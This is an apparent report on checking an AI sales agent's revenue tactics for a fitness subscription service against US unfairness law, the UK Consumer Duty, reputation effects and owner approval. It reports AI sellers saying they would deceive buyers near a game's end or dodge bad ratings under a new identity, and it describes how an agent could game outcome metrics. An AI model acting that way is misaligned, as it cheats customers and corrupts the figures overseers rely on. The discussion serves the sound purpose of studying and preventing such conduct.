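If a tactic passes the unfairness test, the agent still has to follow its mandate and other laws, such as the rules on total prices. It should also ask before using any tactic that singles out vulnerable customers.

### Tactic B, step by step

Suppose every message in the long cancellation chat is true, so the agent moves on to the losses. The agent expects 2,000 people a month to give up on cancelling, and a survey of customers in a similar position suggests that 200 of them will be glad they stayed. The other 1,800 will each pay $144 for three months of something they tried to cancel. That comes to $259,200 for each month's requests, or about $3.1 million for a year's. The loss per person is nearly three times what Orkin's customers each lost over four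 years.

The service could argue that the harm is avoidable because 3,000 people get through the chat. But customers don't learn about the chat until they try to leave, and the agent designed it to make them give up. The 1980 policy statement treats this kind of conduct as the main target of the unfairness test because the seller creates an obstacle to the customer's own decision.

A better argument is that customers who give up will see another charge a month later and can try again. If a court accepted this and counted only the first month's $48, the loss would still be $86,400. Einav and colleagues' research on forgotten subscriptions also suggests that many customers will miss the later charges.

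The gain to the 200 customers who are glad would match the $259,200 only if each valued the three months at $1,296 more than they paid. The service could also give them most of that benefit by making one offer beside the cancel button.

Tactic B fails the test, even though the service might claim that the extra money lets it charge everyone less. Gabaix and Laibson's model shows that competition can have this effect, but the agent has not proposed a price cut. If the service passed on the whole $259,200, that would only equal what the 1,800 customers lost, and the time customers spent in the chat would still be a net loss. The agent should therefore stop using the tactic.

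The closest real case is the FTC's August 2025 suit against the operators of LA Fitness. The agency says tens of thousands of customers reported difficulty cancelling, and they could often cancel only at certain times or by speaking to particular managers. In its complaint, the FTC puts the unwanted charges at hundreds of millions of dollars. According to FindLaw, a legal information site, the first claim is for unfairness under section 5 and another is under ROSCA, the subscription law at issue in the Amazon Prime case. These are allegations, but tactic B could expose the fitness service to the same two claims.

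### Tactics A, C and D

Tactic A would be a close case on unfairness alone. Each extra customer would lose at most $8 a month and would see the full price before paying, so a court might decide that they could have left. The agent doesn't need to settle this, because advertising $40 for a service that costs everyone $48 fails the question about deception. Showing the correct total on the last screen may not correct the misleading first impression. Doxo, an online bill payment service, agreed to pay $2.1 million to settle FTC claims that included misleading customers about fees, according to Law360's *Doxo To Pay FTC $2.1M Over Misleading Ads And Fees*.

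Tactic C also fails on deception, since the timer shows a false deadline. It might pass the rest of the check, because a hurried buyer pays the same $48 as everyone else and can cancel the next month. An agent that checked only for unfairness could therefore approve the tactic despite the false deadline.

The answer for tactic D is unclear. Customers can decline the extras, but in the invented figures most of the gain came from people who showed signs of harm. The 1980 statement lists "undue influence over highly susceptible classes of purchasers" as a possible unfair practice, such as selling fraudulent cures to cancer patients. The FTC says it acts on this ground only against substantial, coercive-like practices that cause significant injury, and an ordinary offer of a training plan is neither fraudulent nor coercive.

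Whether the tactic is unfair depends largely on whether the buyers wanted what they bought. If most of them used their plans, the loss may be small. The case for unfairness would be much stronger if many buyers never opened their plans and the agent kept making offers after customers refused. The agent should show the owner the records of use and refusals and wait for a decision.

### Objections to giving an agent this test

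An agent trying to raise revenue may estimate the effects of its own plan too favourably. For tactic B, it could guess that 1,500 of the 2,000 customers would be glad and that each would get $50 more in value than they paid. Their total gain of $75,000 would exceed the other 500 customers' total loss of $72,000, so the tactic would pass. With figures from the survey, the tactic fails the same calculation by a wide margin.

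Courts have dealt with a similar problem in human executives, and the treatment of Qchex's statement suggests that an agent's own opinion about a benefit should count for nothing without records or a survey to support it. A person or a separate model should also check the figures. Li and colleagues found that most of the models that broke rules could recognise their violations when asked afterwards. A model's judgement therefore has some value, even though it had not stopped these models from acting. The agent should be free to reject its own plans using its own judgement, but not to approve a contested one.

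Lost time is harder to value than lost money, but the agent can often get around this by trying several hourly values. If the 3,000 people who get through the cancellation chat each spend 20 minutes on it, they lose 1,000 hours, which is worth $15,000 at $15 an hour and $60,000 at $60. The result for tactic B is the same with either figure. If the chat delayed everyone but stopped nobody, customers would lose only time, and a plain cancel button would still serve them better at any positive hourly value. Emotional harm is a bigger gap in the test, because the FTC says it will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A message that makes customers feel guilty without costing them money could pass, so the owner should keep the separate rule against guilt in sales chats.

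When deciding whether harm was "reasonably avoidable", the courts in these cases paid attention to what customers actually knew. The agent can likewise measure what customers do, rather than assume that they read every line and check every bank statement. If 40% of the people who start to cancel don't finish, it shouldn't assume that a reasonable person would have finished. The law still expects some care from customers, and a court might not help someone who ignored several clear reminders, but an owner can choose to protect that customer anyway.

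Regulators usually apply the test after the harm has occurred, when they can examine complaints and payment records, but an agent has to decide in advance. The statute covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury, so forecasting is part of the test. Before Orkin raised its fees, it had a forecast with the number of accounts and the expected gain, and it could have used the same figures to estimate what its customers would lose. For a new tactic without such data, the agent could try it on paid volunteers who know they are in an experiment. If it can't get a reliable estimate that way, it should ask the owner before it involves any customers.

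## Judging by outcomes: the UK Consumer Duty

The US unfairness test prohibits certain practices. Financial firms in the United Kingdom must also be able to show that their customers are well served. Under the Consumer Duty, their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has required them since 31 July 2023 to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers", meaning consumers and some small businesses. The duty reflects lessons from payment protection insurance, which banks sold to many people it didn't suit.

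### The rules and the four outcomes

The FCA explained the Duty in *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* (2022). Three rules apply to everything a firm does for its retail customers:

- Act in good faith. The firm must be honest and open, and must not exploit customers' biases, such as their tendency to give too little weight to a later renewal fee.
- Avoid causing foreseeable harm. This means harm that a prudent firm could have predicted from what it knew or should have known. One example is a customer who can't cancel because the process is unclear.
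- Help customers pursue their financial objectives. Someone with a savings account, for instance, should be able to withdraw the money without unreasonable obstacles.

More detailed rules cover four areas, which the FCA calls outcomes.

| Outcome | What the firm should achieve | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Products and services | The product meets the needs of a defined group, and the firm sells it to that group | A firm markets a risky investment to people with few savings |
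| Price and value | The price is reasonable for what the customer gets | Charges are likely to exceed an investment's extra return over cash |
| Consumer understanding | Customers can make informed decisions in time | The firm relies on a box marked "I have read the terms and conditions" |
| Consumer support | Customers can use what they bought, complain and leave | A claims process is so complex that many people give up |

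The standard is what a prudent firm in the same business would do, so it varies with the product and the customers. Firms can still make a profit, and they don't have to prevent a bad choice by a customer who understands the risk.

### Friction and vulnerable customers

Friction is anything that slows a customer down. The FCA accepts friction if the firm can show that it benefits customers, such as a video about risk that people must watch before buying a high-risk investment. Friction that deters customers from acting in their own interests is called "sludge". In one of the FCA's examples, a firm raises the interest rate on a savings account but pays it only to customers who find and select a discreet button on its website, knowing from its own data that many won't.

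Leaving a service should be at least as easy as buying it. A firm may offer a customer who wants to leave a reason to stay, but it shouldn't make customers phone and then sit through a long attempt to change their minds.

A process can also be too easy to complete. In July 2025 the FCA reported that some online loan applications lacked steps that slow people down and left out information they needed, such as costs. An agent that tests pages for conversion rate, the share of visitors who buy, will tend to remove such steps.

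Customers in vulnerable circumstances should get results as good as everyone else's, which may mean treating them differently. In one of the FCA's examples of poor practice, a customer who can't read print or braille asks for emails that software can read aloud, but the bank keeps sending letters.

### What a firm has to measure

Under the Duty, a seller needs evidence of what happened to its customers, whereas with only a list of forbidden acts it could defend itself by showing that it did none of them. The FCA suggests looking at usage records, reasons for cancelling, the points at which people abandon a process and the causes of complaints, and having staff pose as customers. It also cites a January 2022 survey in which 18.6% of bank and building society customers who had a problem didn't report it.

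Firms also have to find out whether customers understand what they read. They usually show a message to people like the intended readers, ask them what it means, and rewrite it if people misunderstand it. The fitness service could ask 200 new subscribers what they will pay next month and what happens if they do nothing.

Firms must then compare groups of customers, because an average can hide a badly served minority. Suppose 1,000 people buy a training plan from the service and 50 of them show signs of harm. If 20 of those 50 open the plan, along with 760 of the other 950, the overall rate of 78% looks healthy, but the rate is 40% among those showing signs of harm and 80% among the rest. The FCA asks firms whether they analyse outcomes in as much detail as they use to target sales. A firm whose agent selects customers for offers already has the data for that analysis.

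At least once a year, the board must review the results, including whether any group of customers is doing worse than others, and agree what to change. The FCA can ask for the report and the data behind it.

### What the FCA has found

Much of the FCA's public work on the Duty consists of reviews of good and poor practice. The FCA lists at least twelve between September 2024 and July 2026. *Consumer Duty board reports* describes one that covered the first annual board reports from 180 firms.

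Another, *Outcomes monitoring* (2026), included a survey of 56 firms. Some used conversion rates as evidence that customers were doing well. A firm that did this with an AI sales agent would treat the agent's success at selling as proof that it was harmless. Other firms relied on figures that change only after the harm has happened, and many could not explain the thresholds they had set. Boards often approved reports without challenging them. One firm agreed on remedies for its confusing customer chats, but later evidence showed that it was still passing customers between staff.

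The FCA also described firms that had acted on their data. One examined the applicants it had rejected and found that some paid partners were sending it people without enough income or savings, so it ended two of those partnerships. Another, which sold high-risk products, compared customers' net deposits with their declared income. It individually reviewed customers above a threshold and closed the accounts of those who were borrowing to trade. The fitness service could use a similar check before it allowed tactic D.

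A third firm added a chat service to its app and cut the average time to a first response from 22 hours to under two minutes. The time to resolve a query fell from four days to under three hours. These figures show faster service but don't measure whether customers made better decisions. The FCA also selected the cases as good examples, so they can't show whether customers in general have done better since 2023.

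A separate survey of 38 firms, published on 10 July 2026 and summarised in CMS's *FCA Review*, covered products and services. Some firms had defined their target customers too generally, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on approach to products and services consumer duty outcome* (2026).

### Complaints about vagueness and cost

The Duty sets few fixed numerical standards, such as how long a customer may wait on the phone, so a firm can't be certain in advance that it complies. The FCA responds that flexible standards can cover new products, and it publishes examples partly because firms asked for them. Firms' complaints about this uncertainty have some merit, since they were still setting thresholds they couldn't explain three years after the Duty began, though some may not have tried very hard.

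Wholesale firms, which deal mainly with other businesses, objected that the Duty burdened them more than the FCA had intended. On 30 June 2026 the FCA proposed to narrow the Duty's reach, according to *FCA CP26/23 Consumer Duty* (2026) by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The proposal would exclude business with customers outside the UK and clarify when firms that jointly supply a product can rely on one another, according to BVRLA, the vehicle rental and leasing trade body. Simmons & Simmons expects final rules in early 2027 (*Consumer Duty View+*, 2026). The Duty's basic requirement would still protect UK consumers.

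Firms have also struggled to record customers' vulnerabilities without breaching data protection law. Financial Planning Today reports that the FCA promised to clarify this in early 2026. For small firms, the FCA accepts a few well-chosen measures and a simple log of problems and actions.

### Statements on AI agents

The FCA has not written separate rules for AI. In December 2025 its executive Jessica Rusu said that the Duty and rules that hold senior managers personally responsible would apply to AI agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

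The FCA's board also commissioned *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in consumer finance. It concluded that the Duty works well while people make the decisions and AI only helps or advises them. The Duty becomes harder to apply when a person merely approves what the AI has prepared, and harder still when the AI acts continuously and a person only watches. A customer may agree once to a service that then makes thousands of small decisions, and may not notice any harm until later. AI-set prices could also make it hard to tell useful personalisation from charging some people more for nothing extra. Most respondents wanted clearer interpretation of the existing rules rather than a new system.

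The consumer group Which? told the study that AI tools could enable "exploitative personalisation", and wants the FCA to test its existing rules against autonomous agents.

In November 2026 the FCA published its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Its main concern is agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026). The FCA also wants agents to have clear limits (O'Hanlon, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, 2026). The firm and its senior managers remain responsible for meeting the rules (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026).

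### If the Duty covered the fitness service

The Duty doesn't apply to fitness subscriptions, but the owner could adopt its approach. Tactics A, B and C would fail even without new data, because they obscure the total cost, obstruct leaving and exploit a bias with a false deadline. The owner could approve tactic D only with evidence that the buyers benefit, including those who show signs of harm.

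The agent would have to report five measures each month. Three build on figures the rewritten mandate already requires, and the two on understanding and extras are new.

| Measure | Where the figure comes from | When to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling: time taken, and share of requests completed the same day | Payment system and test accounts | Leaving takes longer than joining, or the share falls |
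| Unused subscriptions: share of paying subscribers with no workout in 30 days | Workout and payment records | The share rises after a change |
| Understanding: share of new subscribers who know the price and that it renews | Survey of a random sample, a week after joining | Fewer than 90% answer correctly |
| Extras: share opened within 30 days | Purchase and usage records | People with signs of harm open fewer than others |
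| Complaints, refunds and abandoned chats | Support and payment systems | Any of the three rises |

The owner should be able to justify each threshold. If 5,000 people sign up each month, a 90% pass mark still allows 500 of them to misunderstand what they have bought, so the owner may want to raise it.

### Outcomes as a limit on the agent

Measuring outcomes can reveal a tactic that nobody thought to forbid. The rewritten mandate bans making cancelling harder than signing up. An agent could follow those words literally by keeping cancellation slow and making signing up just as slow. Or it could email departing customers an offer of a "free month" that turns into a paid subscription. That offer wouldn't change the cancellation process, but it would increase the number of unused subscriptions.

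Some measures change too slowly to prevent harm. Under tactic B, the share of cancellation requests completed the same day would drop to 60% immediately, but the people who gave up wouldn't count as inactive until 30 days after their last workout. By the third month, about 6,000 of the service's 106,000 subscribers would be people who had tried to cancel. The owner therefore needs at least one measure that changes within days, and should try a new tactic on a small group first.

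An agent can also improve a figure without helping anyone. If it hid the cancel button so well that only 1,000 people found it, and cancelled all 1,000 subscriptions immediately, its same-day cancellation rate would be 100%. It could reduce "unused" subscriptions by counting an opened email as use. Wells Fargo staff similarly gamed a measure by entering false phone numbers to keep customers out of a survey. The owner should fix the definitions and use test accounts to look for people the figures leave out, such as those who search the help pages for "cancel".

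How the owner combines the measures with revenue also affects what the agent does. Suppose the owner deducts $100 from the agent's score for each customer who gives up on cancelling. Tactic B brings in $144 from each of them, so the agent still gains $44 per customer and has reason to continue. A fixed limit avoids this problem, because no amount of revenue makes up for crossing it. But the agent may then push each measure up to its limit, and the customers it fails could all be vulnerable, so the owner should apply the limits to each customer group as well as to the total. Monthly figures for small groups will be erratic, so the owner may need to combine several months.

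Finally, a firm can blame a bad result on the customer. The Duty sometimes allows this, since customers remain responsible for risks they understood and accepted. An agent could report that everyone who paid for an unused plan had seen the price and clicked "buy". The FCA says a firm can expect customers to take responsibility only if it has been open and honest with them. If a firm knows that many customers will miss a step, the FCA also expects it to make the step simpler. If the survey shows that 500 new subscribers misunderstood the renewal terms, the agent should have to rewrite the page and test it again before it can blame them.

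## Measuring whether short-term gains cost long-term trust

Even an owner who cares only about profit has a reason to refuse some harmful tactics, because they could damage the firm's reputation. Some people go further and argue that reputation makes consumer regulation largely unnecessary. Either way, four conditions have to hold:

- Customers notice the harm.
- They connect it to the firm that caused it.
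- They can take their business elsewhere or warn other people.
- The firm values its income in later years enough to give up money now.

### When honesty pays

Economists have studied the last condition in most detail. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models a market in which no court enforces promises and managers care only about money. A firm can promise high quality and secretly supply something cheaper. Two other assumptions strengthen the effect of reputation: customers always know who sold them a product, and they tell one another about it without effort or expense. A firm that cheats one customer therefore loses all its future sales of anything customers can't check before buying.

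Even in this market, firms keep their promises only if cheating would cost them more in future profit than it brings in now. Suppose honest trading earns a firm $100,000 a year more than it could make in any other business. At an interest rate of 5%, that income is worth $2 million today, so a trick that brings in $1.5 million once isn't worthwhile. If the firm is short of cash and has to borrow at 20%, the same income is worth only $500,000, so the trick becomes profitable.

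Fierce price competition can weaken a firm's reason to protect its reputation. If rivals push the price down to cost, an honest firm earns nothing extra, so it has nothing to lose by cheating. Klein and Leffler conclude that customers have to pay a premium for reliable quality, and compare this premium to "protection money".

They also explain that the restraint can weaken because cheating is more profitable when new customers haven't heard about it or old ones forget it. The fitness service, for example, signs up 5,000 new people a month.

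### The break-even point for tactic B

Tactic B, the long cancellation chat, brings in $288,000 from each month's requests. If it also puts people off joining, the owner can work out how many lost sign-ups would cancel the gain. About 5% of subscribers leave each month, so a subscriber pays $48 a month for 20 months on average, or $960 in total. This is the subscriber's lifetime value, the total revenue or profit a firm expects from one customer.

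Dividing $288,000 by $960 gives 300 lost sign-ups a month, or 6% of 5,000. The service would lose that many if about one in seven of the 2,000 people who gave up on cancelling discouraged one other person from joining. The result changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Gain from a month's requests | Value of a lost sign-up | Lost sign-ups that cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's forecast | $288,000 | $960 | 300 |
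| New subscribers leave at 10% a month | $288,000 | $480 | 600 |
| People who give up pay for one extra month | $96,000 | $960 | 100 |

This calculation omits refunds, legal costs and the time staff spend on complaints, and it uses revenue instead of profit. It also gives all payments equal weight, although the money from tactic B arrives within three months and a new subscriber's payments arrive over a much longer period. Former customers who would have rejoined in January may not come back. The damage could also outlast the tactic. If the owner removed the chat after one month but bad reviews kept sign-ups 300 lower for a year, the service would lose about $3.5 million.

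Nor does the calculation include the customers' losses, which would continue even if sign-ups never fell.

### The newspaper experiment

*Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) provides good evidence that customers avoid a tactic. It studied 1.39 million readers who reached the paywall of a large European newspaper in the summer of 2018. The newspaper offered each reader a trial subscription with randomly chosen terms. The trial lasted two or four weeks, cost nothing or €0.99, and either renewed automatically or ended unless the reader chose to continue. The full price was €34.99 a month, after a cheaper introductory period. To cancel, a subscriber had to phone, write, email or use the newspaper's contact page.

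When the trial renewed automatically, 35% fewer readers took out any subscription during the trial period. Miller and colleagues estimate that adding about €4 to the price of the trial would have had the same effect. Over the whole study, which followed subscriptions for 20 months after the trial, 23% fewer readers ever subscribed. Many people apparently expected to forget to cancel, so they didn't sign up.

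Miller and colleagues estimate that a subscriber who no longer wanted the newspaper had an 85% chance each month of failing to cancel. Among people still subscribed after a two-week trial, about half of those on automatic renewal didn't visit the site in the next two weeks, compared with 9% of those who had actively renewed. Both groups were small, with fewer than 90 people each.

The newspaper lost subscribers, but it didn't clearly lose money. Automatic renewal brought in more revenue at first, although the difference was no longer statistically significant by month 16. After 20 months, the estimated gain was about 2.5 cents for each reader who saw the offer. Miller and colleagues also simulated choosing which readers to offer automatic renewal. Revenue was highest when a large majority got the offer, and subscriber numbers were highest when only a small minority did. The revenue figure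 covers only subscriptions, and a newspaper with fewer readers may also earn less from advertising.

*Trial Length, Pricing, and Rationally Inattentive Customers* (2025) presents a theoretical model with the same trade-off. A firm earns more from a long trial because more customers forget when it ends, but customers who expect to forget are less willing to start one.

The newspaper told readers about the automatic renewal before they signed up, but the fitness service's customers would not discover Tactic B's chat until they tried to leave. New customers could avoid it only if earlier ones had warned them.

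### Cases with little or no backlash

Some tactics don't seem to drive customers away. When StubHub added fees late in the purchase, buyers were no more likely to leave over the following year. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments, aggressive designs angered people but mild ones did not.

Online advertising offers longer-running evidence. A platform that shows more adverts, like one that uses dark patterns, earns more now by making its service less pleasant, though advertising isn't a dark pattern in itself. Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no adverts to a random 0.5% of its users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, drawn from this group and from ordinary users. The researchers asked each person whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a sum between $5 and $100, and paid some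 of them to do it.

The median user without adverts wanted $31.95 and the median user with adverts wanted $31.04, a difference that was not statistically significant. Users with adverts spent 9.4% less time on the site, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't treat this as evidence of harm, because clicking on an advert takes people elsewhere. The survey covered only people who still used Facebook, so it could have missed people the adverts had driven away. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns Facebook.

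Pandora, an American music service, got a different result. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups and gave each group a different number of adverts for 21 months. More adverts led people to listen less, and the long-run effect was three times as large as a month-long test would have shown. Some listeners also switched to the paid version, so annoying them partly benefited Pandora.

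### AI sellers near the end of a game

Klein and Leffler point out that reputation stops keeping a firm honest if everyone knows when the firm will close. In its last period, the firm has no future sales to lose, so it cheats. Customers expect this and stop paying extra, which removes the reason to be honest in the period before, and so on back to the start. Reputation can still work if nobody knows the closing date.

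Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested how AI sellers approach such an ending. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played ten sellers and ten buyers over ten rounds. A good product cost $4 to make and sold for $8. A poor one cost $2, but a seller could advertise it as good and charge $8. Buyers learned a product's quality after paying and could then rate the seller.

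The researchers also interviewed the sellers during the game. Every seller said it would sell poor goods if the current round were the last and its reputation would then disappear. About 63% said they would erase a bad reputation by re-entering the market with a new identity, which Klein and Leffler's model does not allow. In their reasoning during play, the sellers discussed deception more in rounds 8 to 10.

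These were answers to hypothetical questions that mentioned the profit from cheating, so they don't establish what the sellers would have done. Bad ratings also never lost a seller any sales in the game, because buyers could afford everything on sale and bought it all. A seller that cared only about profit would have cheated from the first round, and many didn't. The evidence from people is stronger. Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay in which sellers received 44% more negative feedback before they left the site.

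In another version of the game, sellers could back their claims with a deposit. A buyer who received a poor product advertised as good could pay $1 to challenge the seller and collect the $8 deposit. Average sales of misrepresented goods fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per game, while sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625. The penalty applied immediately, so it also worked in the last round. It had much less effect when the researchers told sellers about a price war. The fitness service could similarly promise to pay $100 to anyone it charges after they have asked to cancel.

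An AI agent may face a last round even when its firm doesn't. If the owner judges the agent on each month's revenue, or replaces it every few months, next year's losses never count against it. GPT-6 Astra earned the top score in Vending-Bench's single simulated year without lying, so short horizons don't make cheating inevitable. But an owner who wants the agent to protect the firm's reputation has to judge the agent over a longer period.

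### What ordinary page tests miss

Most A/B tests count sales over days or weeks, which is often too short to detect a change in how customers feel about a firm. In a second Pandora experiment, described in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, the effect of adverts on listening took more than a year to settle.

The tests also miss losses that appear later or elsewhere. A refund may come a month after the sale, and complaints go to a different department. People who never came aren't in the data. Among readers who accepted the newspaper's trial, conversion to a paid subscription was 1,200% higher with automatic renewal. A firm that looked only at those readers would have missed everyone who turned the trial down because of the automatic renewal.

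A longer test of the same kind wouldn't detect damage that spreads by word of mouth. If a customer shown tactic B writes an angry review, visitors in both groups can read it. Sign-ups then fall equally in both groups, so the comparison shows no difference.

### A better test

Google faced this problem with the adverts beside its search results. Its researchers' paper *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a test that separates how people react to seeing more adverts from what they learn by seeing them for months. The fitness service could adapt this test, but the owner should use it only for tactics that have passed the earlier checks, which would already rule out a false deadline.

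Suppose the agent wants to send subscribers a weekly email about training plans.

1. Choose 5,000 of the 100,000 subscribers at random and keep them free of the agent's new sales tactics for at least a year.
2. Send the emails to a fixed group of other subscribers for about three months. The same people must stay in the group, because an effect that builds up slowly won't show if the members keep changing.
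3. Treat both groups identically for a month, with no emails to either. If the people who used to receive them still buy less or cancel more often, the emails have changed their behaviour.
4. For earlier results, send the email each day to a few randomly chosen people who have rarely had one, and compare them with those who have had it for weeks. A growing gap suggests that people are learning to ignore it.
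5. If the tactic could affect reputation, use it in some cities and not in others, and compare new sign-ups for a year.

Step 1 needs a long period as well as a large group. If 5% of the 5,000 subscribers cancel in a month, the owner could rule out chance only if the rate among everyone else reached about 5.6%. After a year, a monthly rate of about 5.2% would be enough.

The owner should reject a profitable tactic if it exceeds a limit on any outcome measure the agent already reports, such as refunds, complaints and unused subscriptions, or on the share of new subscribers who cancel within 60 days. The owner should write down these limits before the test starts, when there is no profitable result to defend.

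Long tests are expensive, and Google's team had very few completed studies to use in predicting the next result. But the tests led Google to cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

### Where reputation protects customers

Reputation works best for things that people buy often, judge quickly and can get elsewhere. A café that starts serving weak coffee may lose its regulars within weeks, and the owner will know why. Reputation works less well in four situations.

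Customers don't return after one-off purchases, such as a funeral or a wedding venue, so the only risk to the firm is what they tell others. Online reviews increase that risk, although sellers can fake them or start again under a new name.

Customers don't complain about harm they don't notice. A visitor who buys because of tactic C's timer pays the normal price and may never learn that the deadline was false.

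Customers have no alternative when a seller is a monopoly or when its whole industry uses the same tactic. Nieman Lab's *The end of “click to subscribe, call to cancel”?* (2021) cites a study of 526 American news organisations, of which only 41% made it easy to cancel online. Some former subscribers told Nieman Lab that they resented having to phone to cancel, but another newspaper might have required the same.

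Finally, customers may blame themselves. Someone who finds three unwanted payments on a bank statement may decide they should have been more careful, and neither complain nor warn anyone. Tactic B depends partly on this reaction. With tactic D, the customers harmed most may also be the ones who keep buying, so they could appear in the service's figures as its most loyal customers.

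## Showing the tactic to the principal

An owner can have reasons to reject a tactic that no sales test measures. Many people would refuse to wear customers down in a cancellation chat even if nobody ever complained. An AI agent therefore needs to find out whether its principal approves of a tactic, as well as what the tactic earns. Informed endorsement is the principal's approval of a tactic after a plain description of what it does to customers. One argument holds that an agent with a broad mandate has no permission to use a tactic that would fail this test:

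1. A broad mandate such as "raise revenue" stands for what the principal wants.
2. The principal would reject this tactic after reading a plain description of it.
3. The mandate therefore doesn't cover the tactic.

### Does a vague goal stand for what the principal wants?

A café owner who tells a new manager to "get more people in" hasn't agreed to fake reviews. She didn't mention them because a full list of exceptions would be endless and she assumed the manager knew not to use them.

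But some people may prefer a vague instruction because it gets them a result they wouldn't ask for openly. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with die rolls. Each of 597 participants rolled a die in private ten times and earned one cent for every point reported. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, while reporting a six every time would earn 60. One group reported its own rolls. The other groups had to let a machine report for them, and each instructed it in a different way.

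| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Typed in each roll | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Chose the number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Picked one of three datasets: honest, sometimes too high, or always six | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

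In a second experiment with 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first experiment.

Participants could earn the same extra money through the machine under any of the three methods. Those who wrote rules had to specify the false number themselves, while those who used the dial only had to set it towards profit. An owner who types "raise revenue" is doing something much like setting that dial all the way to profit.

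The stakes were a few cents, and no identifiable person lost money. The middle settings of the dial are also ambiguous, so some people who chose one may not have had a false report in mind. But the gap between 75% and 15% is too large for misunderstanding alone to explain.

People behaved similarly in older experiments without machines. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, by Kuang, Dana and Weber, participants were significantly less generous when they could divide money in ways that left the effect on someone else uncertain. In one version, they could avoid finding out, at no cost, how their choice affected another person's payment. Many did so and acted less fairly. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result with a double-blind experiment designed to rule out other explanations.

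Sharing a decision had a similar effect. *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a choice between keeping $6 and giving someone else $1, or keeping $5 and giving them $5. Most people who decided alone split the money equally. When two people decided together and the unfair split required both to choose it, each was much more likely to choose the $6.

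*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide. Recipients got significantly less when principals used agents, and in many cases close to nothing.

An owner who reads only the revenue figures is conveniently ignorant, like the people who never looked at the other person's payment. The mandate does reflect what this owner wants, which is more money and no details. The agent can't distinguish this owner from one who trusted it, because both gave it the same instructions. But it can describe the tactic to both, which saves the trusting owner from a mistake and makes the other decide whether to allow it.

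### Would the principal reject the tactic?

The die-roll results give some reason to think so, because many people who would accept a lie from a machine wouldn't dictate one.

Köbis and colleagues also asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, for a human agent and for a machine. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, close to the rate among people who wrote rules. Outside raters put the figure at 40%. The researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. So writing in ordinary language instead of rules doesn't seem to make people much less honest. But instructions about a die roll leave little room for vagueness, while a business goal in plain English can be as vague as the dial.

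These figures also show that a principal won't always refuse a plainly described tactic. A quarter of the participants asked for dishonesty to gain a few cents, and the fitness service stands to gain far more from tactic B.

The agent is also a poor judge of what its owner would say, because a revenue goal gives it a reason to predict "yes" for whatever sells. In the October 2026 edition of its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them to help people reflect, without treating a guess about what someone would eventually decide as a decision they have made (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from businesses.

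The agent can still use its prediction of the principal's answer to decide what to ask about. If it expects a "no" or isn't sure, it should wait for the answer. Waiting needlessly loses the firm a few days of extra sales, which is less serious than wrongly launching a tactic that takes money from customers who may never get it back.

### Does a likely "no" put a tactic outside the mandate?

A broad mandate gives the agent some freedom to do things differently from how the principal would have done them. The owner may think the agent's new subject line is ugly, but the agent had permission to write it. If the agent lost its authority whenever the owner disliked a choice, it would have to ask about everything, and the owner would gain little from having an agent.

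The argument works only when the owner would object to more than the tactic's style. An agent should ask whether the tactic takes money from people who didn't mean to spend it, depends on customers not understanding it, or would embarrass the firm if a customer read the plan. Tactic B does all three.

Even then, the argument shows only that the agent needs the principal's permission. That permission might not make the tactic right, because customers have no part in the decision.

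### What Amazon's managers knew

Managers may also learn about a harm without stopping it. The FTC's case over Amazon Prime put many of the company's internal documents before the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2025), which describes what managers learned about people who joined Prime without meaning to.

Amazon's own surveys of departing members showed that many had joined unintentionally. In March 2019, staff wrote in a document for a meeting on "Prime signup frustration" that "customers sign up without knowing they did". Russell Grandinetti, a senior vice president, was required to attend, and company practice was for everyone at the meeting to read the document. He later gave the design teams guidance on the problem. That November he received another memo, about customers who had struggled with how, where and when to cancel.

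The two executives who ran Prime knew more. Neil Lindsay knew that changes to a sign-up button had reduced the number of people enrolled without their consent, and Jamil Ghani received a memo stating that some members hadn't realised they were joining. Both received a longer memo on the problems with joining and leaving Prime. In another document, an employee called unintentional enrolment "an unspoken cancer" that the company needed to correct. The FTC also quotes the remark that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world".

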